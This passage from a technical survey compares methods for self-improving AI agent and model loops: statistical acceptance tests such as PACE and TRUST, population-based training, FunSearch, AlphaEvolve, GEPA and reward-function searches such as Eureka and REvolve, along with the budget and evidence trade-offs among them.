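The test's ability to detect improvements also depends on the size of the bet. If it stakes half the wealth each time, wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63 percent of the decisive tasks. A candidate that wins 60 percent is a real improvement, but the test would usually reject it, and more tasks wouldn't help. Staking a fifth of the wealth would allow the test to accept this candidate, but would take about 150 decisive tasks on average, while PACE's experiments used 40 validation problems in total.

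ZayxShawn tested PACE on agents whose prompts contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so that removing it was a large, known improvement. The keep-best rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30 to 42 percent of them failed to help. PACE accepted only the real improvement. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE raised accuracy by 74 points with little variation between runs, while keep-best raised it by an average of 54 points and varied widely. PACE also used about 18 percent fewer evaluations.

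A fixed-size paired test did equally well on accuracy and errors, so most of the benefit came from requiring strong paired evidence, while early stopping mainly saved computation. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, keep-best gained 18 points and PACE gained 14.

PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates can still accept five on average. The guarantee also assumes that a useless candidate has at most an even chance of winning each decisive task, regardless of earlier results. Candidates shaped by earlier results on the same tasks can violate this assumption. ZayxShawn presents PACE's resistance to validation re-use as an experimental finding, not a theorem.

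### An error budget for the whole run

The strictest tests limit the chance of even one false acceptance in a run. *BaseRSI* (2026), which describes a loop for a model that works with images, uses Holm's procedure for this. The procedure orders the candidates by p-value and compares the smallest with α divided by the number of candidates, the next with α divided by one fewer, and so on. The loop produced 269 candidates over eight generations. If the procedure covered all of them with α at 5 percent, the best candidate would need a p-value below 0.0002, which takes at least 13 wins with no regressions.

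Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, relax this standard. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are seriously worse than the versions they replace:

FER = E[F / max(R, 1)].

FER stands for false evolution rate. R is the number of accepted changes, and F is the number of those that lower true quality by at least a tolerance ε. TRUST keeps the FER below a chosen budget q.

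In the simplest version, the loop divides the budget evenly among the rounds and multiplies each round's share by one plus the number of changes accepted so far. With a budget of 0.30 over 30 rounds, the loop tests the first candidate at a level of 0.30/30 = 0.01, which requires a wealth of 100. After four acceptances, the level rises to 0.05 and the required wealth falls to 20. The threshold falls because one mistake is a smaller fraction of five accepted changes than of one. A language model can also assign more of the budget to candidates that look promising. It does this before seeing the current test results, so the guarantee holds even if its judgment is poor.

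Gao and colleagues account for validation re-use with an explicit assumption. They set the tolerance at 10 points and the correction for re-use at 0.01 on their scale, or 2 points of score. Their proof holds only if a candidate whose true loss is 10 points or more still shows an average loss of at least 8 points on re-used tasks. They give no way to estimate the correction from data, so the guarantee depends on an educated guess.

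The tolerance also makes the guarantee weaker than it may appear. Even an edit that changes nothing can pass, because every tie is evidence against a 10-point loss. If each bet stakes half the wealth on a fresh task, 86 ties in a row would bring the wealth to 100. Several changes that each lose 9 points would also all count as acceptable.

Gao and colleagues compared five tests on three benchmarks with two models, using 30 rounds and five runs per combination. Two of the tests came from SGM, an earlier method that limits the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run. These are averages over the six combinations:

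| Test | Final gain, points | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Improving candidates accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| SGM, Hoeffding version | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| SGM, Bernstein version | 0 | 0% | 0% |

TRUST made far fewer mistakes than the keep-best rule, but its final gain was only 1.2 points higher, and keep-best finished ahead in two of the six combinations. TRUST's advantage is clearer in stability, where the largest drop from an earlier level in each run averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 for keep-best.

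TRUST rejected six of every seven improving candidates and still finished first, probably because many of the improvements overlapped, so accepting one captured much of the benefit of the others. The SGM tests were too cautious. One accepted no changes, and the other accepted three across all its runs.

### What caution costs

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for programs in general, no test that always finishes can both reject every non-improvement and accept every available improvement. The proof relies on programs that refer to the test itself, so it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary test errs. In practice, the shortage of evidence is the more immediate problem.

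In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming tasks. A model produced 288 modifications to the code around a frozen model. On separate tasks, about a third of the modifications appeared to meet a preset standard of a 5-point gain from previously failed tasks and limited change elsewhere. The acceptance test, which used 48 validation tasks, passed only two modifications.

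Some of that third probably looked good by luck. Cai and colleagues later retested three promising modifications that the loop had not adopted, and confirmed that one improved performance by at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks. Its estimated contribution in the original validation was 14.6 points, but the loop did not accept it because the lower end of the confidence interval was 3.8, below the required 5.

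Cai and colleagues also derive a *performance ceiling* for tests with two gates. One gate requires a large enough gain from tasks the incumbent fails. The other limits the average change on tasks the incumbent handles to δ. To guarantee an overall improvement, the test has to assume that all of the permitted change is a loss. The gain must therefore exceed (1 − Z)δ plus the measurement error ε, where Z is the failure rate. But no gain can exceed 1 − J, where J is the incumbent's average reward. The test can thus accept an improvement only while

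J < 1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε.

If every task is pass-or-fail, Z equals 1 − J and the ceiling becomes (1 − ε)/(1 + δ). With a permitted change (δ) of 5 points and a measurement error (ε) of 3, the test rejects any further edit to an agent that already solves 92.4 percent of its tasks, even one that breaks nothing.

This ceiling comes from the test, not the agent. Cai and colleagues get past it with a rule that subtracts each candidate's measured losses instead of the largest permitted loss. Evaluation still requires more runs near a perfect score because the remaining gains are smaller. In the worst case, halving the distance to a perfect score at least doubles the number of runs any reliable rule needs.

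Caution also slows a loop that hasn't reached a ceiling. Wang (2026), in *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent*, gives a simple bound on how long improvement should take:

expected rounds ≤ V/(pΔ),

where V is the gap between the current validation score and the maximum, p is the minimum chance that a round produces an improving edit, and Δ is the minimum size of the gain. Each round closes the gap by at least pΔ on average, and the total can't exceed V. With a gap of 20 points, a 10 percent chance and gains of 2 points, the bound is 20/(0.1 × 2) = 100 rounds.

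That calculation assumes the loop accepts every improving edit. If it accepted only 14 percent of them, as TRUST did, the bound would grow to about 700 rounds. The bound also holds only if p and Δ stay above fixed minimums until the gap closes, but helpful edits usually become rarer and smaller as a loop goes on. Wang acknowledges that we can't tell from logs whether an undiscovered improvement exists.

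Wang distinguishes plateaus where the loop stops accepting edits from those where it keeps accepting edits that raise the validation score without helping on separate tasks. The first kind can result from a shortage of good edits or, as Cai's experiment shows, from a test with too little evidence to detect them. A developer can tell which cause applies by retesting some of the rejected edits on many more tasks.

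A low acceptance rate doesn't by itself mean that a test is too strict. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system that writes graders for agent tasks, kept only 4 edits in 32 rounds, even though its rule required only better agreement with the official labels on validation tasks. Other safeguards can do more harm than testing. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of agents that detect faked medical images, testing changes before admitting them improved performance by 17.5 points. Capping admissions lowered performance by 24.0 points because the cap also blocked repairs, and restoring old snapshots lowered it by 4.5 points because this discarded what the agent had learned since.

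### When a test can do better than chance

SAGE and GRASP produced gains even though Zeng and colleagues found that common selection methods pick the better of two skills only about half the time. The methods in Zeng and colleagues' study had only one or two attempts per skill on a task to judge from, while GRASP compared whole libraries on 36 tasks, in a setting where the right skills could double the agent's accuracy.

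GRASP's experiments also support part of Zeng's finding. Moll and colleagues ran all the usual tests but ignored the results, and selected edits either at random or by letting the model that wrote them choose. Final accuracy was 67.2 percent with random selection and 70.8 percent with the model's choices, a difference well within the variation between runs. When they used the test results to select edits, it was 88.8 percent.

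A test needs many more tasks to detect a small improvement than a large one. Suppose an edit changes the outcome on 10 percent of tasks. If it fixes 9 percent and breaks 1 percent, the gain is 8 points, and an exact paired test at the 5 percent level needs about 110 tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If it fixes 6 percent and breaks 4 percent, the gain is 2 points, and the test needs about 1,600 tasks for the same chance. A pool of 200 validation tasks, like the one Gao and colleagues used for TRUST, is large enough to detect the 8-point gain but far too small for the 2-point gain.

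## Population-based evolutionary search

An acceptance test compares one incumbent with one candidate, and the loop must discard one of them even when there are too few tasks to tell which is better. A population-based search can keep both and choose between them later, based on what each one leads to.

### Five operations on a population

The vocabulary comes from evolutionary algorithms, which borrowed it from biology.

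| Operation | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | A population with its scores | The candidates that will be parents |
| Mutation | One parent | A copy with some changes |
| Crossover | Two or more parents | A child that combines parts of each |
| Elitism | The best candidate so far and a new generation | A generation that includes that candidate, unchanged |
| Migration | Good candidates from one of several separate groups | Copies of them in another group |

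Suppose four prompts score 70, 62, 58 and 51. Selection picks the top two as parents, and mutation and crossover turn them into four children, which score 66, 64, 59 and 48. If the children replace the whole population, the best score falls from 70 to 66, so having a population doesn't prevent a decline. Under elitism, the prompt that scored 70 replaces the child that scored 48, so the best measured score can't fall, just as under a keep-best rule.

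### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, applied these operations to models while they train. Their method tunes hyperparameters, the settings that a developer normally fixes in advance, such as the learning rate. Each member of the population is a worker, a training run with its own weights and hyperparameters. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the method went as follows:

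1. Start between 10 and 80 workers with different hyperparameters.
2. Train each worker separately, and score it by its average reward over its last ten episodes.
3. After every 1 to 10 million steps, compare the worker with the rest of the population.
4. If it ranks in the bottom 20 percent, overwrite its weights and hyperparameters with those of a random worker from the top 20 percent.
5. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and resume training.
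6. At the end, return the best worker in the current population.

Suppose one worker's learning rate is too high and its score collapses from 60 to 20. At the next comparison, it replaces its weights with those of a worker that scores 75 and continues training. This is a rollback, except that the weights come from another worker instead of its own earlier checkpoints. It doesn't require an archive, because the better worker is still running on another machine.

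If all the workers decline together, there is no good version to copy. The best worker also overwrites its own weights as it keeps training, so its best weights are lost if it collapses before another worker copies them. Because step 6 considers only the current population, the basic method has no elitism, and a developer who wants to preserve the best checkpoint has to save it separately.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared the method with a baseline that used the same number of workers, which started from random hyperparameters and never copied each other. With 40 workers on a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, the best worker averaged 106 percent of human performance, compared with 93 percent for the baseline. With 80 workers on four Atari games, the average was 181 percent, compared with 147. The gain was smaller with 30 workers on small StarCraft II tasks, at 39 percent compared with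 36. In machine translation, 32 workers slightly beat a carefully hand-tuned schedule, scoring 22.65 to its 22.30 on a standard measure of translation quality.

Populations of 10 or fewer gave more variable and sometimes worse results, while 20 to 40 workers were enough for consistent gains. The copying rule helps explain this. If the ranking doesn't change and copies do as well as their originals, replacing the bottom fifth each round leaves only the top fifth and their copies after four rounds. A population of 10 then descends from only two of its original workers, while a population of 40 descends from eight.

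*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) identifies greedy intermediate comparisons as a key weakness of population-based training. A lower learning rate, for example, may slow a worker at first but help it later, and the method may overwrite that worker before the benefit appears.

### The same method on language models in 2026

Population-based training later helped produce agents that played StarCraft II at grandmaster level, but researchers have seldom used it on language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) report one of the first systematic studies of this in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. In their main experiments on logic puzzles, they trained eight copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each on four GPUs for 66 hours, for a total of 2,112 GPU-hours.

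Because validation scores for language models are noisy, this method copies weights less readily than the 2017 version. Only workers in the bottom quarter can change. If such a worker trails the best one by more than a first threshold, the method changes its hyperparameters but keeps its weights. If the worker trails by more than a second, larger threshold, it also copies the weights and optimizer state of another worker, the donor. Crossover then takes each hyperparameter from the worker or the donor with equal probability, and mutation changes some of them.

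The donor can be a current top performer or one of up to ten saved checkpoints that scored at least as high as the current best worker. This fills the gap in the original method by letting a population that declines as a whole return to an earlier checkpoint.

Xu and colleagues ran the experiment once with carefully tuned starting settings and once with plausible but poor ones, including a higher learning rate. The table shows test accuracy averaged over all eight models and the last fifth of training.

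| Method | Tuned settings | Poor settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight independent runs | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Copying without mutation | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying and mutation | 77.6% | 76.4% |

With poor settings, the independent runs improved at first, then declined, and their average never recovered. Copying alone prevented most of that loss, accounting for 29 of the 36 points between the top and bottom rows. Mutation added the other 7 by moving the population away from the bad settings, which copying couldn't do because every worker started with them.

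With tuned settings, using a population raised the average score by about 2 points but barely raised the best one. The worker with the highest validation score reached 78.1 percent on the test, compared with 78.0 percent for the best independent run chosen the same way. A developer who already has good settings and needs only one model would gain little from using a population.

Part of mutation's benefit may come from better test settings, because mutation could change the sampling temperature used in the tests, which stayed fixed for the independent runs. This doesn't affect the result for copying alone. Workers that copy each other are also not independent, so eight similar scores from one population are closer to one result than to eight. The table also doesn't show how well the independent runs would have done if each had returned to its best checkpoint.

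The population also had higher average scores on three other benchmarks. On one of them, a mixture of maths, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, Xu and colleagues combined the population's final settings into one fixed configuration and trained eight new models with it. These models did better than the original independent runs but worse than the population, so better starting values explained only part of the benefit. In the puzzle experiment, the learning rate rose early and then fell, which no fixed setting could reproduce.

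### FunSearch and its islands

Older evolutionary programming changed code using edits that people had designed in advance. A language model can replace those edits because it has learned from human code how to make sensible changes. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind called FunSearch. The user supplies a starting program with one function to improve and another program that scores candidates. The language model's weights stay frozen.

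FunSearch stores its programs in separate groups called islands. To create a new program, it picks an island at random, draws two of its programs and shows them to the model in order of score, as version 0 and version 1. The model writes version 2, which can combine ideas from both, so one request serves as both mutation and crossover. Separate machines run the new program. If it finishes within the limits and gives a valid answer, FunSearch adds it to the same island along with its scores.

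Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of its islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This rolls back an island's whole population and is also a form of migration. The highest-scoring program overall is always on a surviving island, so a reset can't lose it.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, then draws a group using the softmax rule described earlier. The temperature changes with the number of programs n on the island:

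T = T₀ (1 − (n mod N) / N).

The sampling temperature starts at T₀, falls to half of that after N/2 programs and approaches zero just before the Nth, when it resets to T₀. The search therefore shifts from trying many groups to concentrating on the best one, then returns to trying many. Within a group, shorter programs are more likely to become parents.

The best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with three positions in each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a program that builds a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically used 15 machines to generate programs and 150 processors to score them, and they needed on the order of a million programs to get their results. Only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-point set. At that rate, a researcher would need about 24 runs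 for an even chance of finding it and about 104 for a 95 percent chance.

FunSearch also improved rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. The search used only problems of the smallest size in a standard collection. On those, the evolved rule used 5.3 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.8 percent for the common "best fit" rule. On the largest problems, the figures were 2.5 and 4.9 percent. The advantage grew on problems not used in the search, so overfitting can't explain it.

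### AlphaEvolve and repeatable scores

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, uses stronger models and can edit whole files with hundreds of lines, while FunSearch evolved functions of up to 20 lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that it needs thousands of generated programs instead of millions, which makes it practical to spend around 100 hours of computing on evaluating each one. To save computation, it runs easy tests first and harder tests only on the candidates that do well.

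AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with MAP-Elites, but *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that Novikov's group published few details of it. Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, describe the database of OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. Each island has a grid that sorts programs into cells by features such as running time. A new program competes only with the program already in its cell, so an unusual program can survive even if a conventional one scores higher. At intervals, each island copies its top programs to its two neighbours in a ring.

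This applies elitism to every cell. *GAE* (2026) points out that a cell's program changes only when a better one arrives, so the sum of the scores across the grid can't fall. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's evaluator as deterministic code, so lucky single attempts don't undermine this guarantee.

One of AlphaEvolve's programs found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method of this kind, from 1969, needed 49. Researchers have since removed the need for complex numbers, and *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that works in any number system where division by 2 is possible. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent.

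The results inside Google are useful evidence because they don't depend only on the score that guided the search. Measurements after deployment show that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity. Another program made a matrix operation used in training Gemini 23 percent faster and shortened the whole training process by 1 percent. The search for this program used half of the recorded input sizes and left the rest for checking. Gemini models proposed the edits, so this was a small case of a model improving its own training.

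Google Cloud, in its *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, describes AlphaEvolve as a coding agent for optimization problems. Novikov and colleagues tested whether its evolving database mattered by running a version that always showed the model the original program. This version did clearly worse with the same amount of computation on both problems they tried, with three runs each.

Some searches in 2026 used far smaller budgets. Phung and colleagues ran OpenEvolve with three islands for 100 iterations per domain to write programs that help a planner find an optimal sequence of actions. The results matched or beat the best of five comparison methods in four of seven domains. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten records for $28 with a single champion instead of a population.

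### GEPA and candidates that lead on at least one task

Selecting by average score can discard a candidate that does something no other candidate can. The prompt optimizer GEPA avoids this by recording which candidates score highest on each validation task. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls these candidates a Pareto front.

In each round, GEPA draws a parent from the front and runs it on a small batch of training tasks. A language model reads the attempts and the feedback, then rewrites one of the parent's prompts. If the new version scores higher on the same batch, GEPA scores it on all the validation tasks and adds it to the pool.

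Suppose prompts A and B have opposite strengths on four tasks, and a later revision of A produces C:

| Task | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

If A is the current best when B is evaluated, a keep-best rule rejects B because their average scores tie, and whatever instruction made B good at tasks 3 and 4 is lost. A per-task front keeps both candidates. Each leads on two tasks, so each has a 50 percent chance of being the next parent.

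When C is added, it equals or beats A on every task, so GEPA stops using A as a parent. C now leads or ties on three tasks and B on two, so C has a 60 percent chance of being chosen as the parent and B has 40 percent. B remains available because it is still the only prompt that does well on task 4. *AdaGEPA* (2026) notes that this pruning affects only the choice of parents, so A stays in the pool. At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score, which here is C.

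The rule can also keep a good generalist from becoming a parent. A prompt that scored 0.8 on every task would have the highest average but wouldn't lead on any task, so GEPA would return it at the end without ever trying to improve it. This is much less likely with pass-or-fail scores, because every prompt that solves a task ties for the lead.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six sets of tasks with Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The average score rose from 45.2 to 54.9 percent with about 3,900 attempts per set. Reinforcement learning with 24,000 attempts reached 48.9 percent, though it scored higher on competition maths, at 38 percent to GEPA's 32. They also compared selection rules on four of the sets, where selecting from the Pareto front raised scores by 12.4 points and always revising the top scorer raised them by 6.1.

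GEPA can also use crossover when a system contains several prompts. It finds two lines of descent that have improved different prompts and combines the better version of each prompt. This raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 65.2 to 66.4 percent but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.9 to 52.4 percent. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that poor timing caused the drop, since crossover helps most after both lines have accumulated different improvements.

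Per-task fronts are especially sensitive to noise because a single attempt can determine whether a prompt is on the front. Suppose 20 equally good prompts each have a 10 percent chance of solving a hard task. On average, two will solve it, and GEPA will treat those two as specialists. This may partly explain why GEPA's recorded gains on Terminal-Bench disappeared when Zeng and colleagues re-tested them. Researchers have kept using GEPA on that benchmark and have extended it beyond prompts. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), the best agent from one GEPA search included changes to the code that runs shell commands.

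### What a population costs

Testing 20 candidates on 100 tasks each takes 2,000 attempts per generation, while a search that keeps only the current best version and reuses its saved score needs 100 per round to test one new candidate. Evaluation can easily use more compute than any other part of the search. GEPA used most of its attempts to score candidates on validation tasks, and needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to reach its best performance.

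A fixed budget also forces a choice between width, the number of independent searches, and depth, the number of iterations in each. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) defines the budget as the product of the two. A budget of 100 proposals therefore allows one search of 100 iterations or ten searches of 10, and a method that does well with one division may do badly with the other.

A population of models also needs more storage than an archive of weights, because every worker has an optimizer state. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter. For an 8-billion-parameter model, these take 64 gigabytes at four bytes per number, in addition to 16 gigabytes for the weights. Forty such workers would need 3.2 terabytes for their current states alone. Xu and colleagues greatly reduced the storage needed by keeping the original model fixed and training only a small set of added weights.

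Strong selection also reduces the diversity that makes a population worth the extra computation. Once every candidate descends from the same few parents, the search explores little more than a single line would. Dividing the population into separate islands slows this loss if migration between them is limited. *CodeEvolve* (2025) found that some migration was crucial to its best results, but that too much made the islands alike. In a circle-packing experiment, *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) found that two ordinary islands ended up with similar programs. A method with deliberately different "hot" and "cold" groups kept the groups distinct, and the cold group supplied 68 percent of the top programs.

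The language model can also reduce variety. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes a recurring observation that language models' edits push programs toward particular structures. Weaker selection won't correct this, because islands, grids and per-task fronts can preserve only the differences the model has already produced.

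## One line of descent with rollback compared with a population

Both designs can keep the best measured score from falling, so the choice between them depends on which finds better candidates with the same number of tests. Reward functions for simulated robots allow the most direct comparison, because researchers have tried both designs on them. In these loops, a language model writes several reward functions as Python code, and a reinforcement learning program trains a separate policy with each one. A task score, such as how often the robot opens a drawer, then measures how well each reward function worked. Training uses most of the compute, so it makes sense to measure the budget in training runs.

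### Eureka's greedy search

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that most later work uses as a baseline. GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes 16 reward functions. After training, it receives the best one and a record of how each of its terms changed during training, then writes 16 revisions. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task, each lasting five rounds, so one task could take up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 training runs. Eureka's reward functions outperformed those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks.

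Eureka follows a single line of descent, but it doesn't roll back. Each round revises the best reward function from the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Eureka stores the best one so far separately and returns it at the end. If the best scores in the first three rounds are 60, 72 and 65, the fourth round revises the function that scored 65, even though the one that scored 72 is still stored. Comparing Eureka with a population therefore changes two things at once, because a population follows several lines and can also revise good candidates from earlier rounds.

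### REvolve's result against greedy search

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) argued that Eureka wastes useful reward functions by discarding all but the best one. REvolve spreads 16 reward functions over 13 islands. To create a new one, it picks an island, favoring those with high average scores, and draws parents from it by score. GPT-4 then either changes one term of a single parent or combines the best terms of two. The child joins the island only if its score is at least the island's average.

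REvolve starts with 16 candidates on 13 islands, an average of 1.2 per island. If an island has only one member, a child must score at least as high as that member to join the island. At first, then, REvolve resembles a set of parallel keep-best lines more than one large population.

Hazra and colleagues gave each system seven generations of 16 candidates, or 112 training runs. REvolve's best policies scored higher than Eureka's in simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. People who had taken no part in the search also preferred REvolve's behavior in videos. In two unfamiliar driving environments, new policies trained with REvolve's reward function scored 0.86 and 0.68, compared with 0.73 and 0.57 for Eureka's. The main weakness is that Hazra and colleagues ran each search with only two random seeds.

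*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same ordering with 80 candidates per method. It used a scale where 0 is the result of training on a bare success signal and 1 is the result of training on a human-written reward function. REvolve averaged 1.85 across six tasks and Eureka averaged 1.46, with REvolve ahead on five. RF-Agent, which searches a tree of earlier reward functions, averaged 2.15. The paper's own system, which keeps a shared pool of the five best reward functions, reached 2.49. Every system that could return to older candidates beat Eureka, but neither study tested a single line of descent with rollback.

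### Two systems that hold on to the incumbent

In *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024) addressed a problem with Eureka, which can replace a parent with a worse one. Their system, ROSKA, writes reward functions in batches of six and keeps sampling from the same incumbent until a candidate beats it, which has the same effect as rolling back after every failed batch. If each candidate has a 10 percent chance of beating the incumbent, a batch succeeds 47 percent of the time, and the search needs about two batches per improvement. If the chance is only 2 percent, it needs about nine, which exceeds ROSKA's limit of five batches.

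ROSKA outscored Eureka on all six tasks Huang and colleagues tried. On a task that involved turning an object in a robot hand, it scored 24.3 to Eureka's 9.6. But ROSKA also passes on policy weights, starting each new policy from a mixture of the best earlier weights and random ones, while Eureka trains every policy from scratch. Both systems tried 30 reward functions, and ROSKA used 11 percent less training in total. However, its final policy could accumulate up to 15,000 epochs of training over five rounds, compared with about 3,000 for a policy trained by Eureka.

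Huang and colleagues also report results for ROSKA without inherited weights, which should show what the sampling rule contributes. On all three tasks, the scores and their standard deviations match Eureka's to the last digit. Independent runs would almost never do that, so the researchers probably reused Eureka's results. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about the sampling rule by itself.

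*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit rollback. The system builds reward functions from a pool of modules, each of which rewards one aspect of the task. In each round, a language model writes three revised versions of the pool, and the system trains a policy with a reward function built from each. It discards any version that scores more than 0.1 below the best score so far and merges the modules of the others. If no version passes, it returns to the previous pool and gives the language model feedback on what failed.

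The margin lets a slightly worse version contribute a useful module. Small losses can't build up from round to round, because every version is compared with the best score so far. The merged pool is less protected against losses, because the system has scored only the versions that went into it.

The training budgets in this comparison are nearly equal. MLREF ran three independent searches, each with nine rounds of three variants, for a total of 81 training runs. Eureka ran one search with five rounds of 16 candidates, for a total of 80, and RF-Agent also used 80. Eureka therefore lost the independent restarts of its original design, while MLREF could return the best result from its three searches.

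Liu and colleagues plot the best candidate in each round, averaged over 17 tasks. Eureka starts higher but soon levels off, MLREF starts lower and keeps improving, and RF-Agent falls in between. Liu and colleagues attribute MLREF's steadier progress to rollback. But each point on Eureka's curve is the best of 16 candidates from one run, while each point on MLREF's is the best of nine candidates from three separate runs, so a decline in one MLREF run may not show on the curve.

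MLREF finished last on Shadow Hand and Catch Abreast, the two tasks used to illustrate this stability. It scored 11.75 on Shadow Hand, compared with 17.11 for Eureka and 16.53 for RF-Agent. On Catch Abreast it succeeded 64 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Eureka and 66 percent for RF-Agent. Eureka's later declines didn't affect its result, because it returns the best reward function from any round.

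MLREF had the highest averages, by 25.2 percent on locomotion tasks and 6.6 percent on manipulation tasks. It came first on 6 of the 17 tasks. Much of the locomotion gain came from one of those six, on which it scored 0.997 and the next best method scored 0.701. Liu and colleagues did not test the system with only the rollback removed, so the rollback's contribution is unknown.

### Forty training runs each

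*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) provides the most careful equal-budget test. Its benchmark, BIRD, runs different methods with shared code so that small differences in implementation don't affect the results. The main comparison covers six published methods and 21 tasks, with five or ten independent searches per method on each task. Every method got five rounds of eight candidates, or 40 training runs, except CARD, which trains only one candidate per round. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions.

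REvolve was the strongest published method on three of the four groups of tasks, which is better evidence for populations than the original two-seed experiment. But ERA-S, a greedy method that applies the keep-best rule to batches of eight revisions, beat REvolve in the pooled ranking, and their 95 percent intervals did not overlap. ERA-S had the highest average on 9 of the 20 tasks on which the methods differed, compared with 2 for REvolve.

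Unlike REvolve, ERA-S also has the language model write out a design idea with each reward function, and it starts new policies from earlier weights. The researchers developed the recipe on four of the benchmark's tasks, although the ranking held when they excluded those tasks. The result shows that a single line with rollback can beat a population with equal resources, but it doesn't show that rollback was the reason.

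The benchmark's separate tests of 30 design choices come closer to isolating the cause. The researchers added each choice to simpler methods and measured the effect on nine tasks. Neither a population of 16 nor a pair of islands clearly helped, and neither did plain rollback, which here means revising the best reward function found so far.

With only five rounds, however, these rules can make little difference. A search chooses a parent four times, and the previous round's winner is often also the best so far. Even if performance did not improve across rounds, Eureka's rule and rollback would choose different parents only about twice per search. One of the four design choices that clearly helped was a keep-best rule within each training run, which replaces the final policy in evaluation with the checkpoint that scored highest on the candidate's own reward function.

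The table shows how these studies divided their budgets.

| Systems compared | Budget per task | Single line with rollback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eureka, REvolve | 112 training runs each | None |
| Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R2E | 80 candidates each | None |
| Eureka, ROSKA | 30 reward functions each | ROSKA, with inherited weights |
| Eureka, RF-Agent, MLREF | 80 or 81 training runs each | MLREF, with merged modules |
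| BIRD's published methods, ERA-S | 40 training runs each, about 4 for CARD | ERA-S, with other changes |

### Greedy search on hyperparameters and rules

When a language model proposes the changes, more elaborate rules for accepting them may add little. Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, tested this on a program that predicts income from census data. Claude Opus 4.6 read the program's validation results and proposed new hyperparameters. Greedy search accepted only improvements. Simulated annealing also accepted some worse settings, with probability

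exp((M′ − M)/T),

where M is the current score, M′ is the new one, and the temperature T falls by 30 percent each round. Li set the starting temperature so that a typical loss had an 85 percent chance of acceptance in the first round. By the tenth round, the same loss would have less than a 2 percent chance. A third version ran three agents in parallel, gave them different instructions and kept the best proposal.

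| Search | Mean test AUC | Evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 0.9314 | About 13 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.9313 | About 28 |
| Three parallel agents | 0.9313 | About 33 |

AUC is the probability that the program ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. The three rules' scores differ by only 0.0001, but there was little room for a larger difference because the starting settings already scored about 0.930 and the best result from any method was 0.9317. Li notes that three runs per method can't reliably detect differences below about 0.005, a threshold larger than the total improvement. Greedy search did reach about the same score with less than half the evaluations.

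On a second task, the agent wrote rules for diagnosing breast cancer. Greedy search averaged 95.9 percent accuracy in half as many rounds as annealing, which averaged 94.1 percent. The difference is two cases in a test set of 114, and only about 1.7 times its standard error across the three runs of each method.

Li's explanation is that the model's proposals cluster around conventional settings. If that region has only one peak, accepting a worse candidate doesn't lead to a better peak, and several agents running the same model will climb the same peak. In the census task, an evolutionary method that makes random numerical changes found an unusual combination of settings that none of the model-driven searches proposed. The evolutionary method scored 0.9317 after 50 evaluations, but the best greedy run matched that score after about 15. Li adds that annealing may still help when a problem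 has sharper local optima or the model knows less about it.

### Prompt search with one parent or several

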